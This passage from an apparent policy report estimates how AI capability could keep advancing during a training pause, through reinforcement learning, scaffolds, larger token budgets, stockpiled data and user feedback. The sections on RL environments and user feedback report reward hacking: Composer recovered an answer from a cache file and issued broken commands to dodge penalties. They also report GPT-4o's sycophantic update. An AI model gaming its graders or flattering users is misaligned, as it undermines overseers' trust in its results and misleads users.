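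*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence from controlled experiments, which used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to measure how scores rise with RL compute. Scores followed an S-shaped curve and levelled off at a ceiling. A larger model had a higher ceiling than a smaller one, and it passed the smaller model's final score with about a sixth of the RL compute. The experiments used models far below the frontier and mostly mathematics problems, so the one-sixth figure may not apply to frontier models or other tasks. Still, the results suggest that a developer confined to one base model would gain less and less from RL, and that switching to a stronger base model would work better.

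GPT-5 looks at first like evidence against this. Earlier GPT models had each been roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, and continuing that pattern would have required about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an Epoch AI estimate that GPT-5 instead used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch's analysts thought that its total training compute, including RL, was probably lower too. OpenAI has not published either figure.

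Transformer gives two reasons, both temporary: OpenAI didn't have enough chips, and RL had just become a much more efficient way to raise capability. You estimates that OpenAI owned about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would have occupied at least 200,000 of them, probably more, while the company also needed chips for its customers and experiments. GPT-4.5 had also disappointed, and You believes OpenAI found it worse at coding than the smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. GPT-5 is therefore better evidence about chip supply and the efficiency of RL in 2025 than about the limits of pretraining. Epoch's researchers expected GPT-6 to return to larger runs, and OpenAI's loss started falling again with GPT-5.3.

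### The jump of Claude Mythos Preview

In spring 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the company's trend line, equal to five months of progress. Many observers attribute the jump to the model's size. Mythos belongs to a tier above Opus, previously Anthropic's largest, and may be a much bigger model, though Anthropic hasn't published its size. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, hugobowne's notes on Anthropic's evaluation, reports that Anthropic credited human researchers for the jump. Both explanations could be true, since training a larger model well requires research.

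Claude Opus 4.7, which came out after Mythos Preview, scored only 1 point above the same line, within the margin of error. A better method that worked at every size should have raised Opus 4.7's score too, so this result suggests that size was the cause. It is weak evidence, because Anthropic may have built Opus 4.7 on an older base model made without the new methods.

The other uncertainty is whether Mythos was a single step up or the start of a faster climb. If it was a single step, a ban on larger base models would delay progress by about five months for each such step it prevented. If it was the start of a faster climb, the delay would grow with every month of the ban. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that public models alone are consistent with a single step. With Anthropic's unreleased models included, the recent pace is about 1.9 times the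 old one. METR estimated a factor of about 2, with a range of 1.3 to 3, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. Base models and RL were both improving at the time, and neither estimate separates their effects.

Large models can also contribute without going on sale. When Anthropic held back Claude 3.5 Opus in 2024, the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that the company wanted to use the model to improve smaller ones. Apart from distillation, a large model can write training examples for a smaller one or score its attempts. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* questions whether this was the whole reason, since a dramatically better model would have found buyers even at a high price. Both accounts can be true, because a model may be too expensive for the market and still be useful for training smaller ones.

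### The rising price of RL

In January 2025, Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that all companies were still spending little on RL, and that raising the budget from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its ten-point gain over 3.5, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train in all, according to an Anthropic statement that the software developer Willison quotes on his blog. But when xAI introduced Grok 4 in July 2025, its charts showed RL using about as much compute as pretraining.

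When RL used only a small share of training compute, a developer could multiply it many times with little effect on the total. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase adds 9% to the total. Once RL uses as much as pretraining, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5, so RL can't grow much faster than the company's supply of chips. The current split is unknown for most frontier models.

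Kaplan's own figures are some evidence of diminishing returns. o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o. OpenAI then used about ten times as much RL compute for o3, which scored another 6.5 points higher, less than the trend adds in six months.

*How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025) used charts OpenAI published for o1 to compare RL with longer reasoning at inference. Accuracy in a mathematics competition rose linearly with the logarithm of compute for both, but the line for RL was about half as steep. Raising accuracy from 20% to 80% took roughly 100 times the inference compute or 10,000 times the RL compute. Using rough exchange rates between inference and pretraining, Ord estimated that RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to produce a gain like that from one GPT generation to the next, which used to take 100 times the pretraining compute. Companies could make the first of these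 increases because they started with almost no RL compute.

Ord also suggests that the returns are poor because RL gives the model little information for the compute it uses. In pretraining, the model learns from every token of text, whereas in RL with right-or-wrong scoring, it may write 10,000 tokens or more and receive at most one bit of information about whether the whole attempt worked. As models take on longer tasks, each bit takes more compute to obtain.

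The million figure is shaky because it extrapolates far beyond its data, which come from one company's 2024 charts of one test. It also assumes that RL methods stay the same, but they have changed. Scoring individual steps yields more information per attempt, and better methods waste fewer attempts on problems that are too easy or too hard. If RL had been close to exhausted in late 2025, the public index should have slowed, but it kept rising at about 15 points a year. Better base models may have supplied part of that rise, so it doesn't refute Ord.

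### How much RL each kind of pause would leave

The progress RL could deliver under a ban on larger base models can be roughly estimated from o1 and o3, assuming that every tenfold increase in RL compute adds 6.5 points. If RL compute grows fourfold a year and methods don't improve, capability rises by about 4 points a year, less than a third of the old trend of 13.6. If RL methods also become six times as efficient each year, as in the general estimate of algorithmic progress, the rise is 9 points, which is two thirds of the old trend but only a third of the doubled pace of late 2026. These figures all depend on a single pair of models. The ceilings that Khatri and colleagues found would lower them over a longer ban, and new base models of the permitted size would raise them.

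A limit on loss would also leave RL unrestricted, but a limit on total training compute would count RL too. Under a limit of 10^26 FLOP, a developer whose base model took 6 × 10^25 would have 4 × 10^25 left for all other training. A developer whose model had already reached the limit could not add any RL unless it started again with a base model that was smaller or trained more efficiently. The limit would least restrict companies that have good training methods and are still some way below it.

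The allowance for small updates, 1% of a model's original training compute per year, would have been generous in early 2025, when 1% was enough for a first round of RL. If half of a model's training compute has already gone to RL, the allowance enlarges the RL stage by 2%. If each tenfold increase adds 6.5 points, that yields less than a tenth of a point, or a day or two of ordinary progress. Developers could gain more by aiming the updates at skills the model had never been trained on. They would probably use the allowance for repairs and specialised versions, with little effect on general capability.

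A ban on any weight changes would rule out reinforcement learning (RL). A restriction on hardware would leave RL legal, but RL and customer use would have to share the limited supply of chips, because much of RL's compute goes to running the model to produce attempts. That work can be spread over many separate groups of chips more easily than pretraining can, so inspectors who look only for very large connected clusters could miss much of the RL.

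## Tools, agent software and longer reasoning on fixed models

Under a ban on all weight changes, developers could still change a model's instructions, the tools it can call, the agent software that runs it and the computing power it uses on each task. In 2023 such changes looked like a cheap substitute for training. Some of them add less to today's models, because developers have since trained the same behaviors into the weights. The gains can still be large on long tasks where an agent can check its own work, but users have to pay for most of them each time they run a task.

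### What the early enhancements were worth

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) compared very different methods of improving a trained model on one scale, the compute-equivalent gain. For a model trained with compute C, they estimated the compute C′ that the same kind of model would need to reach the enhanced model's score without the enhancement. The gain is C′/C. For example, GPT-3.5 running in an agent scaffold called LATS beat GPT-4 with ordinary prompting on a set of programming problems. GPT-4 took roughly ten times as much compute to train, so LATS had a gain of more than 10.

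The survey covered tools, prompting, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several solutions, and better data for fine-tuning. Most of the gains were above 5 and some were above 20, and the one-off compute needed was typically less than 1% of that used in the original training. But many of the methods involved fine-tuning, which a complete freeze would forbid. The table separates those methods from the rest, using some of the best-documented cases.

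| Method | New training needed? | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost (share of training compute) | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting (solved examples in the prompt) | No | 2 to more than 26, depending on the test | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | No | More than 9 on several tests | None | Up to 10 times |
| LATS agent | No | More than 10 | None | About 80 times |
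| Toolformer (calculator, search engine and other tools) | Yes | None to more than 20 | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| WebGPT (web browser) | Yes | More than 13 | 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Verifier that picks the best of 100 solutions | Yes | More than 26 | 0.05% | 200 times |

Every method in the table that improves a model without changing its weights makes each answer at least five times as expensive. Fine-tuning a model to use tools costs the developer a small amount once and nothing after that. All three fine-tuning methods would fit easily within an allowance of 1% of training compute a year, so for the models of 2023 it mattered a great deal whether a pause allowed a little training or none.

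Davidson and colleagues expected the combined gain from these methods to be much smaller than the product of their separate gains, because several methods fix the same mistakes. For the three gains that needed no training, that product is equivalent to a 2,000-fold increase in training compute. The estimates also had to rely on other researchers' published results, which tend to show a method at its best. The gain from chain of thought was much smaller when Davidson and colleagues recalculated it with newer models. RL has now taught reasoning models to write out intermediate steps without a special prompt, so most of that gain can no longer be added during a pause.

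### Tools and scaffolds

A bare model can only produce text, so it needs the scaffold to carry out its commands. Current models learned to write these commands in training, so an engineer can often add a new database or program just by describing it in the prompt. The compute-equivalent gain is of little use for measuring the benefit of such tools, because no amount of extra training would let a bare model look up today's share prices.

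*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared scaffolds across five recent models on assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. In the simplest scaffold, ReAct, the model takes an action, looks at the result and repeats. Another scaffold makes the model write a full plan before it acts, and a third divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the three-role scaffold, excluding runs affected by a software fault. For GPT-5.5, the best and worst scaffolds were only 6 points apart.

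The 28-point gap for Opus probably overstates what an ordinary user would gain. ReAct had different web tools from the other two scaffolds, and Starace switched off the models' reasoning mode to save money. A separate planner may help less when the model can plan in its own reasoning.

A better scaffold doesn't have to cost more. On the harder tasks, ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, while the scaffold that plans first averaged about 6. Gemini 3.1 Pro with the plan-first scaffold was the most accurate combination on those tasks, at 86%, and also the cheapest, at $0.23 per correct answer. In the coding tests of *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), changing the scaffold mainly changed the cost. The open model Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task with a single command-line tool and 1.3 million with a scaffold that added search and editing tools, but GLM-5.3, another open model, used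 about 3.6 million with every scaffold.

For software work, the evidence on elaborate scaffolds is mixed. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks in one coding benchmark with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Anthropic's Claude Code. But METR (2026) found no clear benefit when it measured time horizons. Opus 4.5 did about as well with ReAct as with Claude Code, and GPT-5 did no better with OpenAI's Codex than with Triframe, METR's general-purpose scaffold. One reason may be that companies design Claude Code and Codex for work alongside a person. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended its runs by offering further help, although no user was present.

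Small differences between scaffolds can also be due to chance. In a test with 15 tasks, *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that switching scaffolds changed GPT-4o's score by 27 points, but repeating an identical run with Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its score by 13 points.

Better scaffolds can't explain much of the recent rise in METR's time horizons, because METR takes most of its measurements with the scaffolds ReAct and Triframe. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that much of the rise probably came from code interpreters, verification and scaffolds rather than larger models, in which case much of that progress could continue without training. Tools do matter, as Marcus says, but models have become better at using them largely through training.

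Training also fits models to particular scaffolds. Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised Claude Code and Codex for their own models, and even among METR's general scaffolds, Opus 4.5 seems to do better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) reports pairs of scaffolds where one was better with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other with GPT-4o. During a freeze, engineers could still adapt a scaffold to a model, but they could no longer train the model to use a new scaffold well.

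### More attempts and longer reasoning

If a model solves a problem in 10% of independent attempts, ten attempts have a 65% chance of including a correct one (1 − 0.9¹⁰). This helps only if something can identify the correct answer, such as a set of tests for a program. Without a check, the scaffold can submit the most common answer, but this fails if the model gives one particular wrong answer more often than the right one, for example 30% of the time versus 10%.

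When answers can be checked reliably, extra attempts can replace a lot of training. In one of the cases that Davidson and colleagues surveyed, a small version of the coding model AlphaCode wrote a million candidate programs per problem and beat a version with 100 times its training compute that wrote a thousand. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs Use Adequate Labor*, by joelbkr, recounts that METR staff expected the gains from repeated attempts to level off on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, but scores kept rising. Agents on those tasks can usually see their score as they work, so a scaffold can keep the best attempt. Scores within a single long attempt did tend to level off.

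The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run the broadest tests of larger token budgets. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) kept the scaffold the same for six models on five benchmarks and raised the budget to 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, at least ten times the usual limits. When a model's working text grew too long, the scaffold replaced the older part with a summary. The model could also submit another answer after an unsuccessful one. The paper also includes results from two similar tests of hacking skills.

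AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. On medical questions, where models could not check their work, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. Running separate attempts in parallel helped most with self-contained questions and least with tasks where each step builds on earlier ones.

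AISI's most striking result came from short hacking exercises, where raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the length of task the best current models could complete with 80% reliability from about 2 hours to 14. AISI had estimated that new models doubled this length every 4.7 months at the smaller budget, so the sevenfold increase equals about thirteen months of new models. At the larger budget, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and never more than $60.

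But a pause would probably not bring thirteen months' worth of new progress from this source. Anyone willing to pay could already use the larger budget, so the result mostly corrects an underestimate of existing models. The number of people using such budgets could grow during a pause as the price per token falls. The setting was also favourable, because the agents learned whether they had succeeded and could try again if they hadn't. When METR gave Opus 4.5 in Claude Code four times its normal budget of 8 million tokens, the model's time horizon hardly changed.

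Newer models also make better use of large budgets. On AISI's hacking exercises, the yearly trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Extra spending may barely help a model that lacks the necessary skill. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric…* describes a test in which agents could spend up to $10,000 per run on speeding up the training of a small language model. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. The newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved speed-ups of about 1% and 1.5%. Human volunteers needed about $2,500 of work for each percent.

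### Teams of agents

A scaffold can also run several copies of a model as a team, giving them different parts of a task or letting them debate an answer. A team uses more compute than one agent, so a fair comparison gives the single agent the same budget. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning Under Equal Thinking Token Budgets* (2026) made this comparison for three model families and five team designs, using questions that require combining several facts. The single agent generally did as well as the team or better. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team with two to three times the compute of a single agent only matched the single agent's score.

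*PACE* (2026) pooled 360 comparisons between teams and single agents that took several attempts. The teams did better in 24% of them and scored about five points lower on average. They did well at financial research, where agents can look up different facts at once, and badly at software and planning tasks in which each step depends on the one before. Teams add little to what one agent could do with the same budget, so they may be most useful for finishing large, divisible jobs sooner.

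### Longer tasks or more expensive work

If recent gains came mostly from spending more on each task, they could continue for a while without training, but would end once agents cost as much as people. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, points out in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that the cost of a run can rise simply because the agent is doing a bigger job.

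Suppose a person charges $100 an hour, and an agent completes a one-hour task for $3. If its successor completes an eight-hour task for $24, the cost is eight times higher but still 3% of what the person would charge. Redwood doesn't count this as inference scaling, because developers could repeat the gain without making agents less competitive. If the successor instead needed $400 for the eight-hour task, it would cost 50% as much as the person, and one more doubling of that percentage would eliminate its cost advantage.

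Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 came without raising an agent's cost relative to a person's, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is an informed opinion, because Redwood made up its curves for illustration. AISI's data give it some support. Across METR's software tasks and AISI's hacking exercises, the number of tokens an agent needed rose with the human working time to a power of about 0.7 to 1. A task that took a person eight times as long therefore needed about 4 to 8 times the tokens, so the agent's cost relative to the person's stayed the same or fell. If Redwood is right, better models account for most of the recent rise in time horizons, and larger budgets could replace only a small part of that progress during a pause.

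### Old models with better software against their successors

Scores from two well-documented models show how much of a successor's advantage an older model can gain from better software and larger budgets. The Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software repairs, and the Gemini 3 Pro scores come from ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles whose rules the model must infer from a few examples.

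| Model and software | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, early scaffold (SWE-agent) | 33.6% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, SWE-agent with added tools | 49.0% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, best of nine scaffolds | 63.4% | – |
| Claude Opus 4, SWE-agent with added tools | 73.2% | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro alone | 31% | $0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, repeated testing and revision | 54% | $31 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone (public puzzles) | 88.1% | – |
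| Gemini 3.1 Pro, evolutionary search (public puzzles) | 95.1% | $8.71 |

The Claude scores with added tools come from *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026). In that scaffold, Opus 4 beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 24 points. Moving Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the best scaffold in Liu and colleagues' data gained 14 points, or about 60% of that advantage. Some of the improvement from 33.6% may come from a model update rather than software. Anthropic released an updated model under the same name in October 2024, often called Claude 3.6 Sonnet, and the benchmark's labels may mix the two versions. The researchers also caution that teams put different amounts of effort into their scaffolds.

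Different scaffold improvements also tend to help with the same problems. Among the leading systems on this benchmark, stronger systems solved almost every task that weaker ones did. The ten best systems together solved 449 of the 500 tasks, and the best alone solved 396. Combining all ten would therefore add about 11 percentage points if a scaffold could always pick out the right answer.

ARC Prize (2025), the organisation behind the puzzles, tested Gemini 3 Pro with a new scaffold and a larger budget at once. The scaffold, built by the company Poetiq, is a loop that refines candidate solutions using a feedback signal. The score rose by 23 points and the cost by $30 per task, so each additional puzzle solved cost about $130. Within a few months Google had released Gemini 3.1 Pro. The AI company Imbue (2026) reports that this model scored 88.1% without such a loop, and Imbue then raised the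 score with its own scaffold. Imbue used the public puzzles, so its scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, and ARC Prize had already found signs that Google's models had seen ARC data in training. Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over Gemini 3 Pro with the Poetiq loop was large.

At these prices, a million tasks would cost about $0.8 million with Gemini 3 Pro alone and $31 million with the loop. The difference is comparable to the few tens of millions of dollars Anthropic spent training Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Larger budgets therefore suit a small number of valuable problems better than everyday use by millions of people. A restriction on hardware would make everyday use even harder to support, because every extra attempt takes chip time that could serve another user.

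## Data and user feedback collected while training is stopped

A company that cannot train a model can still prepare training material for its next one. Staff can clean text, pay experts to write examples, build practice tasks and record how customers react to the model's output. All five kinds of pause would allow most of this work, although a shortage of chips would slow the parts that rely on running models. The table shows how much of each kind of material could reach users before the next large run.

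| Data work | Use with fixed weights | Use in a small update | Value stored for the next large run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning and selecting text | Better documents for the model to search | Little | Most of its value |
| Expert-written examples | A few fit in a prompt | Teaching particular skills | High |
| Synthetic text and problems | Almost none | Teaching particular skills | High, if it works at full scale |
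| RL environments | Testing models and scaffolds | Teaching particular skills | High, unless the next model finds the tasks too easy |
| User feedback | Filters and saved instructions | Adjusting behaviour and style | High for the requests, lower for the ratings |

### Selecting text and rewriting it

In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the Russian technology company Yandex describes how it collected and filtered data for a model it trained from scratch. Its engineers looked up web pages that would have helped with their test questions, and found only 35% of those pages in the final training data. They had never collected another 41%, and their filters had removed the remaining 24%. They then had a large model label several hundred thousand documents and used the labels to train better filters. Running the best filter on all the text would have taken more than 200,000 GPU-hours,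 so they first discarded most of it with filters that needed less compute.

A fixed model can use the recovered pages immediately if it can search them. In Yandex's tests, a small model with search easily beat a larger one without it on short factual questions. Training the facts into the weights is harder. Yandex cites research by Gekhman and colleagues, who found that models learn unfamiliar facts slowly in fine-tuning and may invent more answers afterwards. A developer can instead resume pretraining an existing base model on new data. Cursor, which sells a code editor, did this with code before applying RL, according to Rush in *A technical report on Composer 2*. Such an update can be large. Yandex used several trillion tokens to update an earlier model this way.

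Synthetic data is text or problems that a model generates. Yandex had models rewrite factual pages in several forms. The founding of Saint Petersburg, for example, might appear in a tour guide's speech, a mock chronicle and a set of questions. In a short trial, a model trained on repeated original pages scored 59.5% on a factual test, and adding rewrites and questions raised the score by 6.9 points.

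In the much longer runs, the expected gains did not appear at first. Yandex thinks each useful fact had become too rare in the larger body of data. Scores improved after the engineers extended the rewriting to about 30% of their factual web pages. If a team can run only small trials during a pause, some of the datasets it stockpiles will produce smaller gains than expected in the first large run, and fixing them will take time that the stockpile was supposed to save.

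### How much algorithmic progress is better data

Beren (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that researchers credit algorithms with gains that came mostly from data. Alibaba's Qwen3 has practically the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but is far better at the tasks people test. Beren attributes almost all of the difference to larger datasets aimed at those tasks, and compares the newer models to a child drilled for an exam since birth. He admits that he offers little detailed evidence, and suggests settling the matter by training old and new architectures on both old and new data.

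*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports such an experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers chose a public dataset and an openly published model recipe, including the architecture, the training algorithm and its settings. They trained models with every combination of recipe and dataset and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With a budget of 10^19 FLOP, moving from the 2019 data to the 2025 data gave the same gain as multiplying training compute by 12, and moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe gave the same gain as multiplying it by 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about 66% of the combined gain.

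The combined gain is less certain than those figures suggest. If the two improvements were independent, together they should be worth 12 × 3.7, or about 44, times the compute. The measured joint improvement was 1.57-fold a year, or only about 15-fold over six years. Either the gains partly overlap or the experiment was too noisy to measure them well.

Yandex ran a similar comparison with far larger models. It trained four versions from scratch on 2 trillion tokens each, using roughly 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP per run, 3,600 times the largest budget in the other experiment. New data raised the average score from 63.0 to 67.0, a new architecture then raised it to 68.6, and better settings brought it to 69.1. Data accounted for 64% of the improvement and helped on all 13 tests. The close match with the 66% above is partly a coincidence, because Yandex measured points on its chosen tests and compared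 its new methods with an already modern baseline. It had also designed much of its data to improve the kind of factual knowledge it tested. But the result shows that data can still matter more than architecture in models much larger than toy models.

Frontier models may benefit less from careful data selection than small models, which have little capacity to waste on poor text. A large model can learn from almost anything useful, and strict filtering may leave so little text that the developer has to repeat it dozens of times. The results also depend on the test. In the experiment on Patel's website, the Pile, a varied dataset with scientific papers, code and legal opinions, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because the tests were mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. Better recipes also let developers train very large models without the run failing, and measuring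 the compute saved in small runs doesn't capture that benefit.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives another reason to credit data for efficiency gains. If efficiency had grown tenfold a year, it would have risen a millionfold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two models' algorithms don't look different enough to explain that. But some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress. Epoch AI concludes that neither data nor the rival explanation, that a few algorithms save more compute as runs grow, fully accounts for the numbers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* credited most of the efficiency gain to the transformer, but it compared architectures and largely didn't test improvements in data.

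*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates that, apart from the well-tuned transformer itself, improvements to the core training method have raised efficiency less than tenfold since 2018. This fits the 3.7-fold gain in the controlled experiment. Beren's claim therefore looks right for pretraining in recent years. It remains a guess for RL because nobody has published the equivalent experiment.

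In the controlled experiment, data improvements raised efficiency by a factor of 1.51 a year. Two years of such work would have the same effect as multiplying training compute by about 2.3, which takes roughly seven months at the 4.5-fold yearly growth rate estimated earlier. But most of the datasets in the experiment were different selections from the same archive of web pages, and better selection from a fixed archive can't produce gains forever. The experiment did not test whether synthetic or expert-written data could sustain the gains after that.

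### Building practice tasks for RL

An RL environment is a simulated workplace for a model, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program or a shopping website. Each task adds an instruction and a grader, often a program, that scores the model's attempt. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in this industry and found that a task usually costs between $200 and $2,000. At those prices, 100,000 tasks would cost $20 million to $200 million, which a large AI company could easily spend during a pause. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year.

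Managing the experts who write tasks and checking their work gave the people interviewed more trouble than money did, so money may not be the main constraint. They also worried about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the job. One founder said that making a grader robust takes many rounds of testing.

That testing would be harder during a pause. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how Cursor's coding agent, Composer, cheated in more sophisticated ways as it improved. In one task, Composer had to rebuild a function that had been deleted from a program, and it recovered part of the answer from a leftover cache file. A grader that today's fixed models cannot fool may still have flaws that the next model will find.

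RL also needs tasks of the right difficulty, which the model solves only some of the time. Developers may drop a task once the success rate reaches about 70%. If a fixed model fails every time, its developer can't tell from the scores whether the task is hard or impossible. A second expert can check by solving it without seeing the answer. Expert solutions also help with training, because fine-tuning can use a single good example even if all the model's own attempts fail.

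Stronger models make much of this work easier. They write examples for smaller models, score those models' attempts and, as Pathways AI notes, make evaluations easier to build. During a pause, developers don't get stronger models to help them, so they have to rely more on experts or on tasks that are easier to create than to solve. Cursor, for example, asks an agent to delete a feature from a working program while leaving the rest intact, then trains the model to rebuild the feature, using the program's existing tests to grade the result. Cursor's Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor, with the same base model. But Cursor also had to create and select harder tasks during the run, because the improving model had begun to solve most of the old ones. A company building tasks for a model that doesn't exist yet has to guess how hard to make them.

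### From a rejected suggestion to changed weights

Cursor's Tab model is one of the best-documented cases of learning from users. It predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer can press Tab to accept. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day (Jain, 2025, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*).

Suppose that the programmer ignores a suggestion and types something else. In a simplified version of Cursor's method, the suggestion gets a reward of −0.25. An accepted suggestion would have earned 0.75, and showing nothing would have earned 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

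0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Showing a suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward only if the programmer is more than 25% likely to accept it. As in other RL, the training program adjusts the weights to make accepted suggestions more likely and rejected ones less likely. The real reward also depends on the size of the edit and on where in the code the next suggestion appears.

The calculation works properly only for suggestions from the current version of the model, so after each update Cursor has to give the new version to users and collect fresh reactions. Each round takes 1.5 to 2 hours, during which about 25 to 33 million requests arrive.

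The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted almost exactly as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the improvement came from showing fewer unwanted ones. Programmers would notice the difference, but it isn't evidence that the model could write code it couldn't write before.

A company could get part of this benefit without changing the model. According to Jain, GitHub's Copilot used a small separate program to score each situation using 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, Copilot showed nothing. If changing the main model's weights were banned, developers could still use new feedback to improve a filter like this.

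The reported gains are smaller for Composer, whose jobs are longer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes rounds of about five hours that each use billions of tokens from real sessions. In a test against the previous version, users kept 2.28% more of the agent's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

A written correction contains more information than a rejection. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether water is wet and wants only "yes" or "no". The model answers with a full sentence, and the user complains. The training program shows the complaint to the same model and recalculates the probability of each token in the original answer. If the probability of an unwanted token falls from 50% to 5%, its score is ln(0.05/0.5), or −2.3,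 and training makes that token less likely even when no complaint is present.

Using this method to train small models on 14,000 real conversations produced modest gains. Qwen3-8B rose from 49.3% to 51.9% on a test of how often a judge prefers its answers, and from 83.9% to 85.0% on instruction following. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8 points on the preference test but lost about 1 point on hard mathematics and coding prompts.

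*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that, without an update, a model can use a correction only while the correction is in its prompt. A scaffold could save the user's instruction and insert it into later conversations, but each saved instruction takes up prompt space and may be wrong for other tasks. For example, someone who wants a one-word answer about water may want a full explanation of a contract.

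### What users can't teach

Users react to what a model already does. A programmer can't accept a good suggestion that the model never makes, and people may stop asking for tasks it always fails at. Feedback also becomes scarcer as tasks get longer. Composer's users usually respond within an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work for hours between replies. Users will then be able to judge a finished result, however.

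The model can also learn to avoid bad ratings instead of doing better work. Composer's training originally discarded examples with invalid commands, so the model learned to issue a broken command when it was likely to fail a task. At another point it avoided risky edits by asking the user questions, because it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the rewards.

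Flattery is harder to detect, because users may like it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training reward. OpenAI thinks several changes that each looked beneficial alone may have caused the problem together. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), it said these changes had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The company also used such ratings when it tested new versions with small groups of users, but they are poorly suited to detecting whether a model has learned to seek approval.

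Feedback saved during a long pause would also lose some of its value. The Tab model learns best from reactions to its own current suggestions, so two years of reactions to a frozen model would be a poor match for its successor. They would still be of some use, since Kleine Buening and colleagues got their gains from old conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Users' requests should stay useful longer than their ratings, because a developer can turn a request into a new task, with its own grader, for any later model to attempt.

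## Whether algorithmic research can advance without large training runs

Algorithmic efficiency comes from better training methods as well as better data. Researchers test new methods, such as new network designs and new ways of adjusting the weights, mostly in trial runs far smaller than those used to train flagship models. How much these trials could achieve during a pause depends on whether what works in small runs also works in large ones, and on how many chips and how much help from AI the researchers have.

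### From an idea to a flagship model

A researcher can test a new activation function, the formula that each unit of a neural network applies to its input, by training two small models that differ only in this formula and recording how much compute each needs to reach the same loss. If the model with the old formula needs 17% more compute, the new formula has a compute-equivalent gain of 1.17. The researcher has to tune both models first, especially the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Otherwise the new formula may look better only because the old one was tested with bad settings.

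The team then repeats the comparison at several sizes, fits a curve of loss against compute for each method, and extends the curves to the size of the planned model. Methods that still look good go into a medium-sized trial together, because improvements that work separately may overlap. The flagship run is the last and most expensive test.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues carried out the early stages of this process for well-known methods. They trained language models with 1.6 million to 29 million weights, and their final experiments took three days on eight V100 chips, which were introduced in 2017. Training their largest transformer took roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP. A run of 10^26 FLOP uses about 500 million times as much compute.

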